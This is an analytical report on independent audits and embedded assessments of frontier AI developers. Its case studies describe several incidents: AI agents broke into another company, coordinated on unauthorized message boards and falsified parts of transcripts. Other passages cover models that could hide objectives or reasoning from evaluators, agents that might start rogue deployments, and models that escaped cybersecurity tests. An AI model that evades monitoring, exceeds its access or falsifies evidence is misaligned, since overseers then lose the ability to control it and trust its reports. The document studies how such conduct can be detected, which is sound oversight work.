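An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it happens.

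An auditor might examine only the best-behaved system. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled, but readers can't conclude from this that the internal tools are too.

The company may also change the configuration. The same model behaves differently with different filters, instructions or tools, so the results of a March test may no longer apply to the product in May if the company has since connected the model to a search engine. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one in use, but they also need to compare the settings.

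Parts of an AI system that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may supply the missing pieces in another, or carry out the task when other software chains many of its actions together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has alarming abilities. An auditor who examines only the parts can therefore wrongly pass or wrongly fail the whole system.

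The fourth mistake is to check the wrong security boundary. A company may guard its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, yet store the model's weights on poorly protected machines. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor checked. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

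Their remedy is to audit the whole company, which is sensible but expensive. A compliance auditor with less time can at least match his verdict to the wording of the commitment. If a company has promised to test "each new model", he can't conclude from one well-tested model that it kept the promise. He needs a list of all the models and a way to check that the list is complete, such as records of what the company's computers were doing.

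### What testing cannot rule out

Auditors could not verify some safety claims even if they could test every system. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and codes increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape control, while evaluators mostly observe what the model does in tests. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that has none, so more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them.

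Seth and Sankarapu define the *audit gap* as the distance between the access that a law or code assumes and the access that independent evaluators can get. They measure both on a five-step scale: observing behaviour, reading documents, grey-box access, white-box access, and assessment backed by a state. They applied the scale to 21 laws, codes and other policy documents, and discuss seven in detail. All seven had a gap. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing scheme, came closest to having none, because many of its claims are narrow enough to test directly. Seth and Sankarapu judged that better access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's AI Act, but that California's SB 53 assumes access that no independent evaluators yet had at any scale.

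Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden objectives is stronger than their ratings. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal texts. In their table of the main cases, they list the same presupposed access for SB 53 and the AI Act, yet they rate one gap as closable and the other as not. Their reading of SB 53 is also debatable, since the law does not require an outsider to certify that a model has no hidden objectives. Their estimate of the access evaluators can get relies on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before developers began to offer employee-like access.

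White-box access would help with part of the problem. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of a model's deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. The experiment required white-box access, which outside evaluators rarely have, and the researchers knew what kind of deception they were looking for. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are too immature to close the gap alone. They propose a trial in which the developer supplies evidence from probes and two related methods, and an outsider reproduces it and compares the results with thresholds set in advance.

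Most compliance questions, such as whether a company ran a test on time, don't depend on this dispute. It matters when a duty depends on whether the model lacks an ability. OpenAI, for example, argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. An auditor can confirm that the company looked for the ability and didn't find it, but should not conclude from this that the model lacks it.

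### Embedded assessments

Outside auditors usually test a nearly finished model through a remote connection, which also tells them little about how the company works. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release. Many of these risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

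An *embedded assessment* is meant to fill that gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. The paper is mainly about the risks of AI that developers use internally, but a compliance auditor could use the same access. An evaluator on the premises can read a procedure, watch somebody carry it out and ask about any differences. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used this kind of access to find a flaw at Anthropic that it described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

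Two of the terms that Charnock and colleagues propose matter most. The first is parity, which means evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. The second is that the company should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. Both sides would agree on these rights before the work begins, along with a way to request more access when something unexpected turns up.

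Both sides can check parity. A company can call almost any arrangement "deep access", but an evaluator can test a claim of parity by asking a member of the risk team what is on his screen. The second term, in the proposal of Charnock and colleagues, requires the company to explain why an auditor can't have a document, whereas the Illinois law entitles him to what is "reasonably necessary", so he may have to explain why he needs it. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

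However, if managers withhold information from their own risk team, evaluators with the same access won't see it either.

Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to stay permanently because developers' systems change so quickly. They point to the American nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and to bank supervisors, who keep a continuous presence at the largest banks.

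### Secrecy, security and cost

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that developers fear outsiders who work inside the company will take its secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable because, besides having a chance to steal weights, an evaluator may learn how engineers solve a problem or overhear a conversation about something outside the assessment. Searching evaluators' bags for disks would not stop them from leaving with this knowledge.

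Homewood and colleagues offer some evidence from other industries of the danger. They cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe a breach at the bank Capital One. By their account, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review of the bank's cloud security and later used it to reach customers' data. These cases show that the risk is real, but not how large it is. "Third parties" is a much wider group than auditors, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many outsiders had access and did no harm.

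Charnock and colleagues reply that on-site work can be safer than remote work. A remote evaluator's credentials travel over the internet, and anyone who steals them may gain access to the weights. On site, the company can make evaluators use its own computers in a locked room, escort them, and check their notes before they leave. Lawyers in American patent cases already read an opponent's source code in this way. They work on a secured computer at the opposing lawyers' office, may not take copies, and have every inspection logged. In the OpenAI pilot that CNA describes, the evaluators had escorts and used company devices that "never left the premises".

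A company can also screen evaluators as it screens new employees, give each of them only the permissions the work requires, and log which files they open. Because evaluators will remember some of what they see, Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before they may join a competitor. They argue that with a strict enough rule, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a rival. They cite the one-year ban on certain senior American bank examiners taking paid work from banks they have supervised. The ban supports their argument less than it seems to, because it does not cover jobs at those banks' competitors.

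Nuclear operators and banks accept inspectors under conditions like these, so security concerns are not a good reason to refuse access altogether. The safeguards may not prevent every leak, however, and they can hamper the auditor. A log of the files he opens shows the company what he suspects, and a company that screens his notes can see what he is about to conclude. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the company's secrets from reaching the auditor's outside contacts and prevent the company from seeing the auditor's tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software of this kind, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

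Legal risk is harder to remove. A federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its breach. A developer may worry that an auditor's notes will similarly end up in a lawsuit, while a rival that refused to be audited has no such notes. The auditor can agree to warn the developer of any demand for documents, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for them. But Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear the risk of embarrassing discoveries, since an assessment that could never produce one would be pointless.

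The objection about cost is weak when it comes to fees. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost even the smallest company covered by the Illinois law less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue, though it would take a larger share from the smaller developers that the law exempts. The larger expense is the time of engineers, lawyers and managers who have to find documents, set up accounts and answer questions. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with the auditor and do an internal review first to fix obvious problems. Charnock and colleagues add that standard contracts would reduce negotiation, and that much of the work resembles taking on a new employee. They expect the burden to fall more heavily on the evaluators, because few organizations are qualified and each has few staff to spare.

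### Access agreed since October 2026

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants outsiders to see this material and report their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This is very close to the parity Charnock and colleagues proposed.

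METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company may remove certain kinds of information only, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may describe the nature of each removal and say whether it was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites a TechCrunch report. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely, while those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. The phrase "worked with Anthropic" therefore doesn't show how much access an evaluator had or whether it could publish freely.

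OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees and cooling-off periods. The access is narrower than at Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

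Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". It has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. When access is partial, this helps readers judge how far to trust a clean result.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. He is right on the published terms, which give assessors only "some of the same resources" as employees, according to need, and leave room for disagreement about what an evaluation needs.

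Both arrangements look closest to AAL-2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues. METR's access at Anthropic may go further in places, but neither company has announced the unrestricted authority, independent funding and team of several auditors that AAL-3 requires. METR will assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and OpenAI's four assessors will study the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. They may find a broken commitment, but nobody has asked them to go through the companies' frameworks and judge whether each commitment has been kept, so neither arrangement is the kind of compliance audit that Illinois will require.

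## What outside reviews of AI developers have done so far

Four projects by METR, published between October 2025 and August 2026, are the main record of what outsiders can learn when a developer shows them more than a finished model. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, took part in the last one. None was a compliance audit, but in each the reviewers ran into problems that a compliance auditor will also have.

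| Project | Question | People and time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, October 2025 | Is Anthropic right that the risk of sabotage by two of its models is very low? | A small team, about ten weeks | Closest to an adequacy review |
| Embedded assessment at Anthropic, March 2026 | How well does Anthropic monitor the AI agents it uses internally? | One person, three weeks | Test |
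| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Could AI agents inside four companies start operating without permission? | METR staff, covering February and March 2026 | Test, with a judgement about safeguards |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | What did OpenAI's agents do when they attacked another company, and why? | Three people, six days on site | Incident investigation |

METR accepts no payment for this work, according to the *Featured Research* list on its website, but it does accept access to models and free use of them.

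### Checking Anthropic's argument about sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. The report describes the exercise as practice for duties that Anthropic's framework might impose in future. METR's task was to judge whether the argument was sound.

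METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. Starting August 20, a small team read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of the data behind Anthropic's tests. The reviewers also saw the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of the autonomy thresholds in Anthropic's framework. A compliance auditor would want that evidence, but METR used it to judge how capable the model was.

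METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny with a brief explanation. In a compliance audit, these answers would be called representations. One assumption was that training had not put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This mattered because Anthropic's case relied partly on the model being unable to reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. A model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn not to write them down. Anthropic answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

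An ordinary follow-up question was thus enough to show that the company's formal answer on a point central to its case was unreliable. As a second check, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact the volunteers and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistency with the checklist. One interview is very little support for about a dozen technical assurances. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. A company that wanted to deceive its reviewers would therefore have had a fair chance of succeeding.

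Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood informally that this review was meant to catch leaks of confidential information and did not extend to its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. METR published its checklist questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It also compared the public and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report and found the redactions justified. The only redactions material to METR's assessment concerned computing estimates and the differences between models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had removed from those passages.

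METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without reasoning about it in words, in which case Anthropic's tests would not make it obvious. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists three and nine. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues in the meantime, although some in the published version were new. Fixing issues during a review is a good way to improve a risk report, but it would be a problem in a compliance audit. A company that repairs a breach during the audit has still committed it, so the published verdict should show the company's compliance before the repair.

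METR handled this better in its later reviews of Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and then the revised version of March 3. It published both reviews with an account of the differences. For these reviews, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR again published an original and an updated review, this time of a section on the dangers of automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. Readers can therefore see what the reviewers thought before Anthropic responded.

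All three reviews most resemble adequacy reviews, since METR was judging whether the company had shown that a risk was low. The resemblance is loose, because METR was assessing an argument about particular models rather than a set of commitments. The 2025 review touched on compliance only once, when METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its framework related to sabotage. An auditor should give such an answer little weight, because it would be the same whether staff had noticed nothing or had kept quiet.

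### From one company's monitoring to four companies' models

In METR's next project, its researcher David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrain its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available throughout to answer questions, according to a summary on the website 4o4-ai. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

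Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and note that it was short, involved one evaluator and covered a narrow range of activity. It tested safeguards, and a compliance auditor could use the result only if the company had promised that its monitoring would meet a certain standard.

The Frontier Risk Report was much broader. METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It tested the companies' most capable internal models, including ones not yet public, and received non-public information about how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six standard sets of test tasks and eight open-ended challenges among the evidence on capability. To judge whether agents would misbehave, METR collected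 incidents from public documents and its own tests, and the companies privately reported others.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It thought they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

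METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages about all four. According to METR's announcement (reposted by backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*), the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes the public report as a summary of findings across the participants. That arrangement probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it is much less suitable for compliance audits, because the public needs to know which company broke which promise.

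METR also had to take the companies' word for some of the evidence. Its confidence in monitoring depended partly on their statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and Anthropic had corrected itself on a closely related point the year before. The evidence was also uneven, because only Anthropic had let a METR researcher work inside the company. METR nevertheless believes that its access was deep enough to let it state limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed. It also argues that assessing a company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing each model at its public release. Regular assessment is also more promising for checking compliance, because a developer can break a promise about internal use months before it releases a model.

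### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public account so far of how outsiders worked inside an AI developer.

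The parties agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be reviewed, June 26 to July 13, although its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise its own infrastructure after July 13. The agreement did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were.

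OpenAI had planned for two days on site, but the visit grew to six because the investigators repeatedly could not tell how much of the evidence they had.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the investigators could say about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 285, selected by OpenAI | Too uncertain for confident conclusions; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day |
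| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | They held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in all, most of them found by a simple search | They held a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board |

The investigators established these figures by comparing the message board the agents had used to coordinate with OpenAI's transcripts of what each agent did. An agent wrote every message, so the collection should contain that agent's transcript. On the second visit the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and got a figure of roughly 30 per cent. It then offered the larger collection, and this time the investigators traced 93 out of 100 messages to the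 exact action that produced them and linked six more to an agent in the collection.

Compliance auditors could use the same method. An auditor given a folder of pathogen tests could choose model versions at random from a list in another system and ask for the test of each. However, OpenAI supplied both records, and the method would not expose a company that had removed the same events from both. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had done so, and relied on its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

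On August 3, after the first visit, the investigators proposed a broader data collection but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the broader collection would need substantial extra time. It provided most of what the investigators wanted only after the random sample had shown how large the gap was. If the investigators had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have written their report from transcripts that OpenAI had chosen and that covered less than a third of the attack.

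The larger collection also changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, mostly as experiments. They found no sign of large-scale falsification but could not rule it out. An auditor of an AI developer therefore has to consider that the product itself may falsify evidence, a problem financial auditors do not usually face.

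OpenAI refused or could not provide some kinds of access. The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data themselves and had to request each dataset. They did speak in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

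The analysis was the greatest weakness. The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which in one case led to a substantially misleading summary of plainly malicious behaviour.

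GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it might have lied to them in its analysis without their noticing, though they saw no specific case of this. In a financial audit, this would be like having the suspect's colleague check the ledgers. They argue convincingly that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. That is a reason to allow more time or add a second model from a different developer, but it does not make the findings more reliable. Even the estimate that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts.

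The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. The value of the computing alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire audit at the lowest assurance level.

OpenAI had much more say over this publication than the four companies had over the Frontier Risk Report. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report, though they paraphrased others. In return, the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced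 how they drafted the report and negotiated the cuts, although they stand by their substantive conclusions.

This was a partial incident investigation. It reconstructed what the agents did but mostly didn't examine why OpenAI's training and safeguards had allowed it. METR has proposed a more thorough version. The Decoder reports that it would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, and that it could take weeks or months. A compliance auditor would have had to start with the safeguards, comparing those OpenAI had in place that July with those it had promised.

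### The audit nobody has published

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks. No audit of Anthropic against its whole framework appears to be public. METR has reviewed Anthropic, but those reviews do not show whether G42 has kept its promise.

Anthropic's more recent rules focus on a different kind of review. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports, which are periodic accounts of the dangers its models pose. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review is required only if both the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers that it has significantly redacted the report. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has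 also been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. These reviews are not compliance audits, though they may well be more useful for safety than a check of dates and signatures.

Anthropic has chosen both METR and the consulting firm Accenture for embedded work, and named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR is investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of cybersecurity tests and into the systems of real organizations.

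Apollo Research will assess four claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. It will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz quotes a condition that Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so. The condition protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it could also keep a lone employee's account of a broken promise out of the report unless Apollo found a document to support it.

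Even employee-level access may not be enough if the team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The experience at OpenAI supports him, since three capable people needed six days on site, and a lot of unreliable help, to reconstruct a single incident. An auditor who has to give a verdict on every commitment in a framework would also lack the freedom METR has at Anthropic to choose what to examine.

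## Reaching a verdict from incomplete evidence

Suppose a company made 30 release decisions in a year and broke its own testing rule in three of them. If an auditor has time to examine only five, chosen at random, he has a 57 per cent chance of missing all three breaches. He could then report truthfully that he found no breach, and readers would probably take this as stronger evidence of compliance than it is.

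### How much a sample can miss

The chance of missing every breach depends on the number of decisions (N), the number of breaches (k) and the size of the sample (n):

Chance of missing every breach = C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula divides the number of samples that contain no breach by the total number of possible samples. For three breaches among 30 decisions, it simplifies to (30 − n)(29 − n)(28 − n) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28). The chance that a sample contains no breach is 57 per cent for a sample of five and 11 per cent for a sample of 15.

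| Sample, out of 30 decisions | Chance of missing a single breach | Chance of missing all of 3 breaches | Chance of missing all of 6 breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| 10 | 67% | 28% | 7% |
| 15 | 50% | 11% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 3% | Below 0.1% |

Random sampling finds common breaches more reliably than rare ones, but a single rare breach, such as an untested release, could do more harm than six late reports.

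The table assumes that the auditor recognizes every breach he examines. If he recognizes only 80 per cent of them, a sample of 15 misses all three breaches 21 per cent of the time instead of 11. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for data protection. An auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 controls each year, and recognizes 80 per cent of deficiencies, has a 32 per cent chance of catching a given deficiency in one audit and a 69 per cent chance over three. But the 69 per cent figure assumes that the deficiency is still there each year. A company can skip the test for a particular release only once, so an auditor who looks only at the past year's decisions gets one chance to notice.

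The same paper recommends choosing the sample by risk. An auditor might examine every release the company rushed out after a competitor's launch, since staff are most likely to skip a test when short of time. This is a good way to find breaches, but a clean result then shows little about the other releases, so an auditor with time for 15 decisions could examine the eight most suspicious and draw the other seven at random.

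None of these percentages applies if the company picks the sample. It could hand over 27 of the 30 files and still hide all three breaches. The auditor should therefore get a complete list of decisions and draw the sample himself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a version of this for records too sensitive to hand over. The company gives the auditor a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. The auditor draws from the fingerprints without seeing the records, and the company must keep the records whose fingerprints he chose. If the company knew in advance which fingerprints he would choose, it could make tiny changes to a record until its fingerprint fell outside the selection. The method also can't reveal a record that the company left off the list.

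### What a suspicious sign is worth

Suppose an auditor compares test dates with release dates. The comparison flags 80 per cent of the commitments the company broke. Because clocks and records contain errors, it also flags 10 per cent of those the company kept. Before looking, the auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the company broke any given commitment. This starting probability is his *prior*. If the comparison flags a commitment, the probability that the company broke it is 47 per cent, not the 80 per cent the auditor might assume.

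Counting cases makes this easier to see. Out of 1,000 commitments, the company broke 100, and the comparison flags 80 of them. It kept the other 900, and the comparison flags 90 of those. Only 80 of the 170 flags are breaches. Bayes' rule gives the same answer as a formula:

Probability of breach after a flag = (prior × flag rate for breaches) ÷ [(prior × flag rate for breaches) + ((1 − prior) × flag rate for kept commitments)]

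= (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ [(0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.10)] = 47%

The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a breach than if there was none. In this example it is 80 ÷ 10, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds of a breach, 1 to 9, by 8 gives 8 to 9, which is a probability of 47 per cent, as before. A second, independent flag of the same strength would raise the odds to 64 to 9, or 88 per cent. But if both flags come from the same faulty clock, the second adds nothing. If the comparison raises no flag, the probability of a breach falls to 2.4 per cent.

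A detection rate is almost meaningless without the rate of false alarms. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) recounts how, in arms control, American intelligence agencies of the 1970s gave their highest rating to any system with at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill points out that anyone can score 100 per cent by declaring a violation every time. An auditor who claims to catch 90 per cent of breaches should also disclose how often he flags companies that complied.

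Nobody has measured either rate for AI developers. There is also no record of completed compliance audits on which to base a prior, so two competent auditors may start from different priors and reach different verdicts. The numbers in these examples are illustrations, and an auditor who reported "47 per cent" about a real company would be claiming more precision than he has. The rule is still useful because an auditor who applies it has to consider how often he would see the same evidence at a company that had done nothing wrong.

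### Why a better audit can make a flag less convincing

The prior also depends on the audit, because a company that expects a good audit has more reason to comply. O'Neill studied this effect when American officials were demanding verification systems that would leave little doubt about Soviet compliance. He showed that a better system can leave the inspector less sure what a suspicious sign means.

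In his model, one government (the Inspectee) decides whether to violate a treaty. The other (the Observer) sees a signal of guilt or innocence and decides whether to accuse the Inspectee. In the main example, an Inspectee that violates the treaty gains between 0 and 1 if it isn't accused and loses 1 if it is. If it complies, it gets 0 either way. The Observer knows these payoffs except for the size of the gain. The Observer gets 1 when it rightly makes no accusation, −1 when it misses a violation, and 0 when it accuses, rightly or wrongly.

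The Inspectee violates the treaty only if the likely gain is larger than the likely loss:

gain × (1 − chance of accusation) > 1 × chance of accusation

Under the original system, about 32 per cent of violations lead to an accusation, so a violation is worthwhile if the gain is above 0.47. Under the improved system, about 47 per cent do, and the gain must be above 0.88. Fewer governments have that much to gain, so the probability of a violation falls from 53 to 12 per cent. The Observer expects this fall and uses the lower probability as its prior in Bayes' rule.

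| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty signal after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Guilty signal without a violation | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of a violation before any signal | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of a violation after a guilty signal | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of a violation after an innocent signal | 50% | 3% |
| Observer's expected benefit | 0.73 | 0.89 |

A guilty signal is much stronger evidence under the improved system, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But the prior probability of a violation is so much lower that the Observer, after seeing a guilty signal, puts the probability of a violation at 50 per cent, the most ambiguous result possible. The improved system is still better, because there are far fewer violations and an innocent signal is now reassuring.

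In equilibrium, the Observer accuses after 62 per cent of guilty signals and the Inspectee occasionally commits a violation. The Observer can't escape the ambiguity by accusing after every guilty signal, because then no violation would be worth the risk, every guilty signal would be a false alarm, and the Observer would have no reason to accuse.

The same effect can appear in a compliance audit. Suppose the auditor improves his comparison of dates so that it flags 90 per cent of breaches and only 5 per cent of kept commitments. The company knows this and cuts its breach rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Out of 1,000 commitments, the comparison correctly flags 18 of the 20 breaches and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 kept commitments. A flagged commitment now has a 27 per cent chance of being a breach, down from 47 per cent under the weaker check. O'Neill counts 50 per cent as the most ambiguous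 result, so by his definition the flag has become less convincing rather than more ambiguous. If the breach rate had stayed at 10 per cent, the chance would have been 67 per cent. The better check makes a flag less convincing only if deterrence brings the breach rate below about 4.7 per cent.

Judging auditors by the share of their flags that prove correct would therefore be a mistake, because an auditor who deters most breaches would score worse than one who deters none.

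### Where the model fails for AI developers

O'Neill meant his model to give insight rather than numerical predictions. It assumes that the inspected side knows how good the inspection is, weighs the odds of getting caught, and loses something substantial if it is. An AI developer may not fit any of these assumptions. Companies will have no track record by which to judge the first audits, and an engineer who forgets to run a test hasn't weighed the odds of getting caught.

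Weak penalties are the most serious problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that a company complies only if complying costs less than the chance of detection times the sum of the penalty and the other losses from detection. Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, so with a 90 per cent chance of detection, the fine alone would justify spending no more than $900,000 on compliance. If finishing a test would delay a release by a week and cost the company $5 million, the fine would not deter the company from skipping the test even if detection were certain. Lost customers, lawsuits or embarrassment would have to make up the difference, and nobody knows how large these losses would be.

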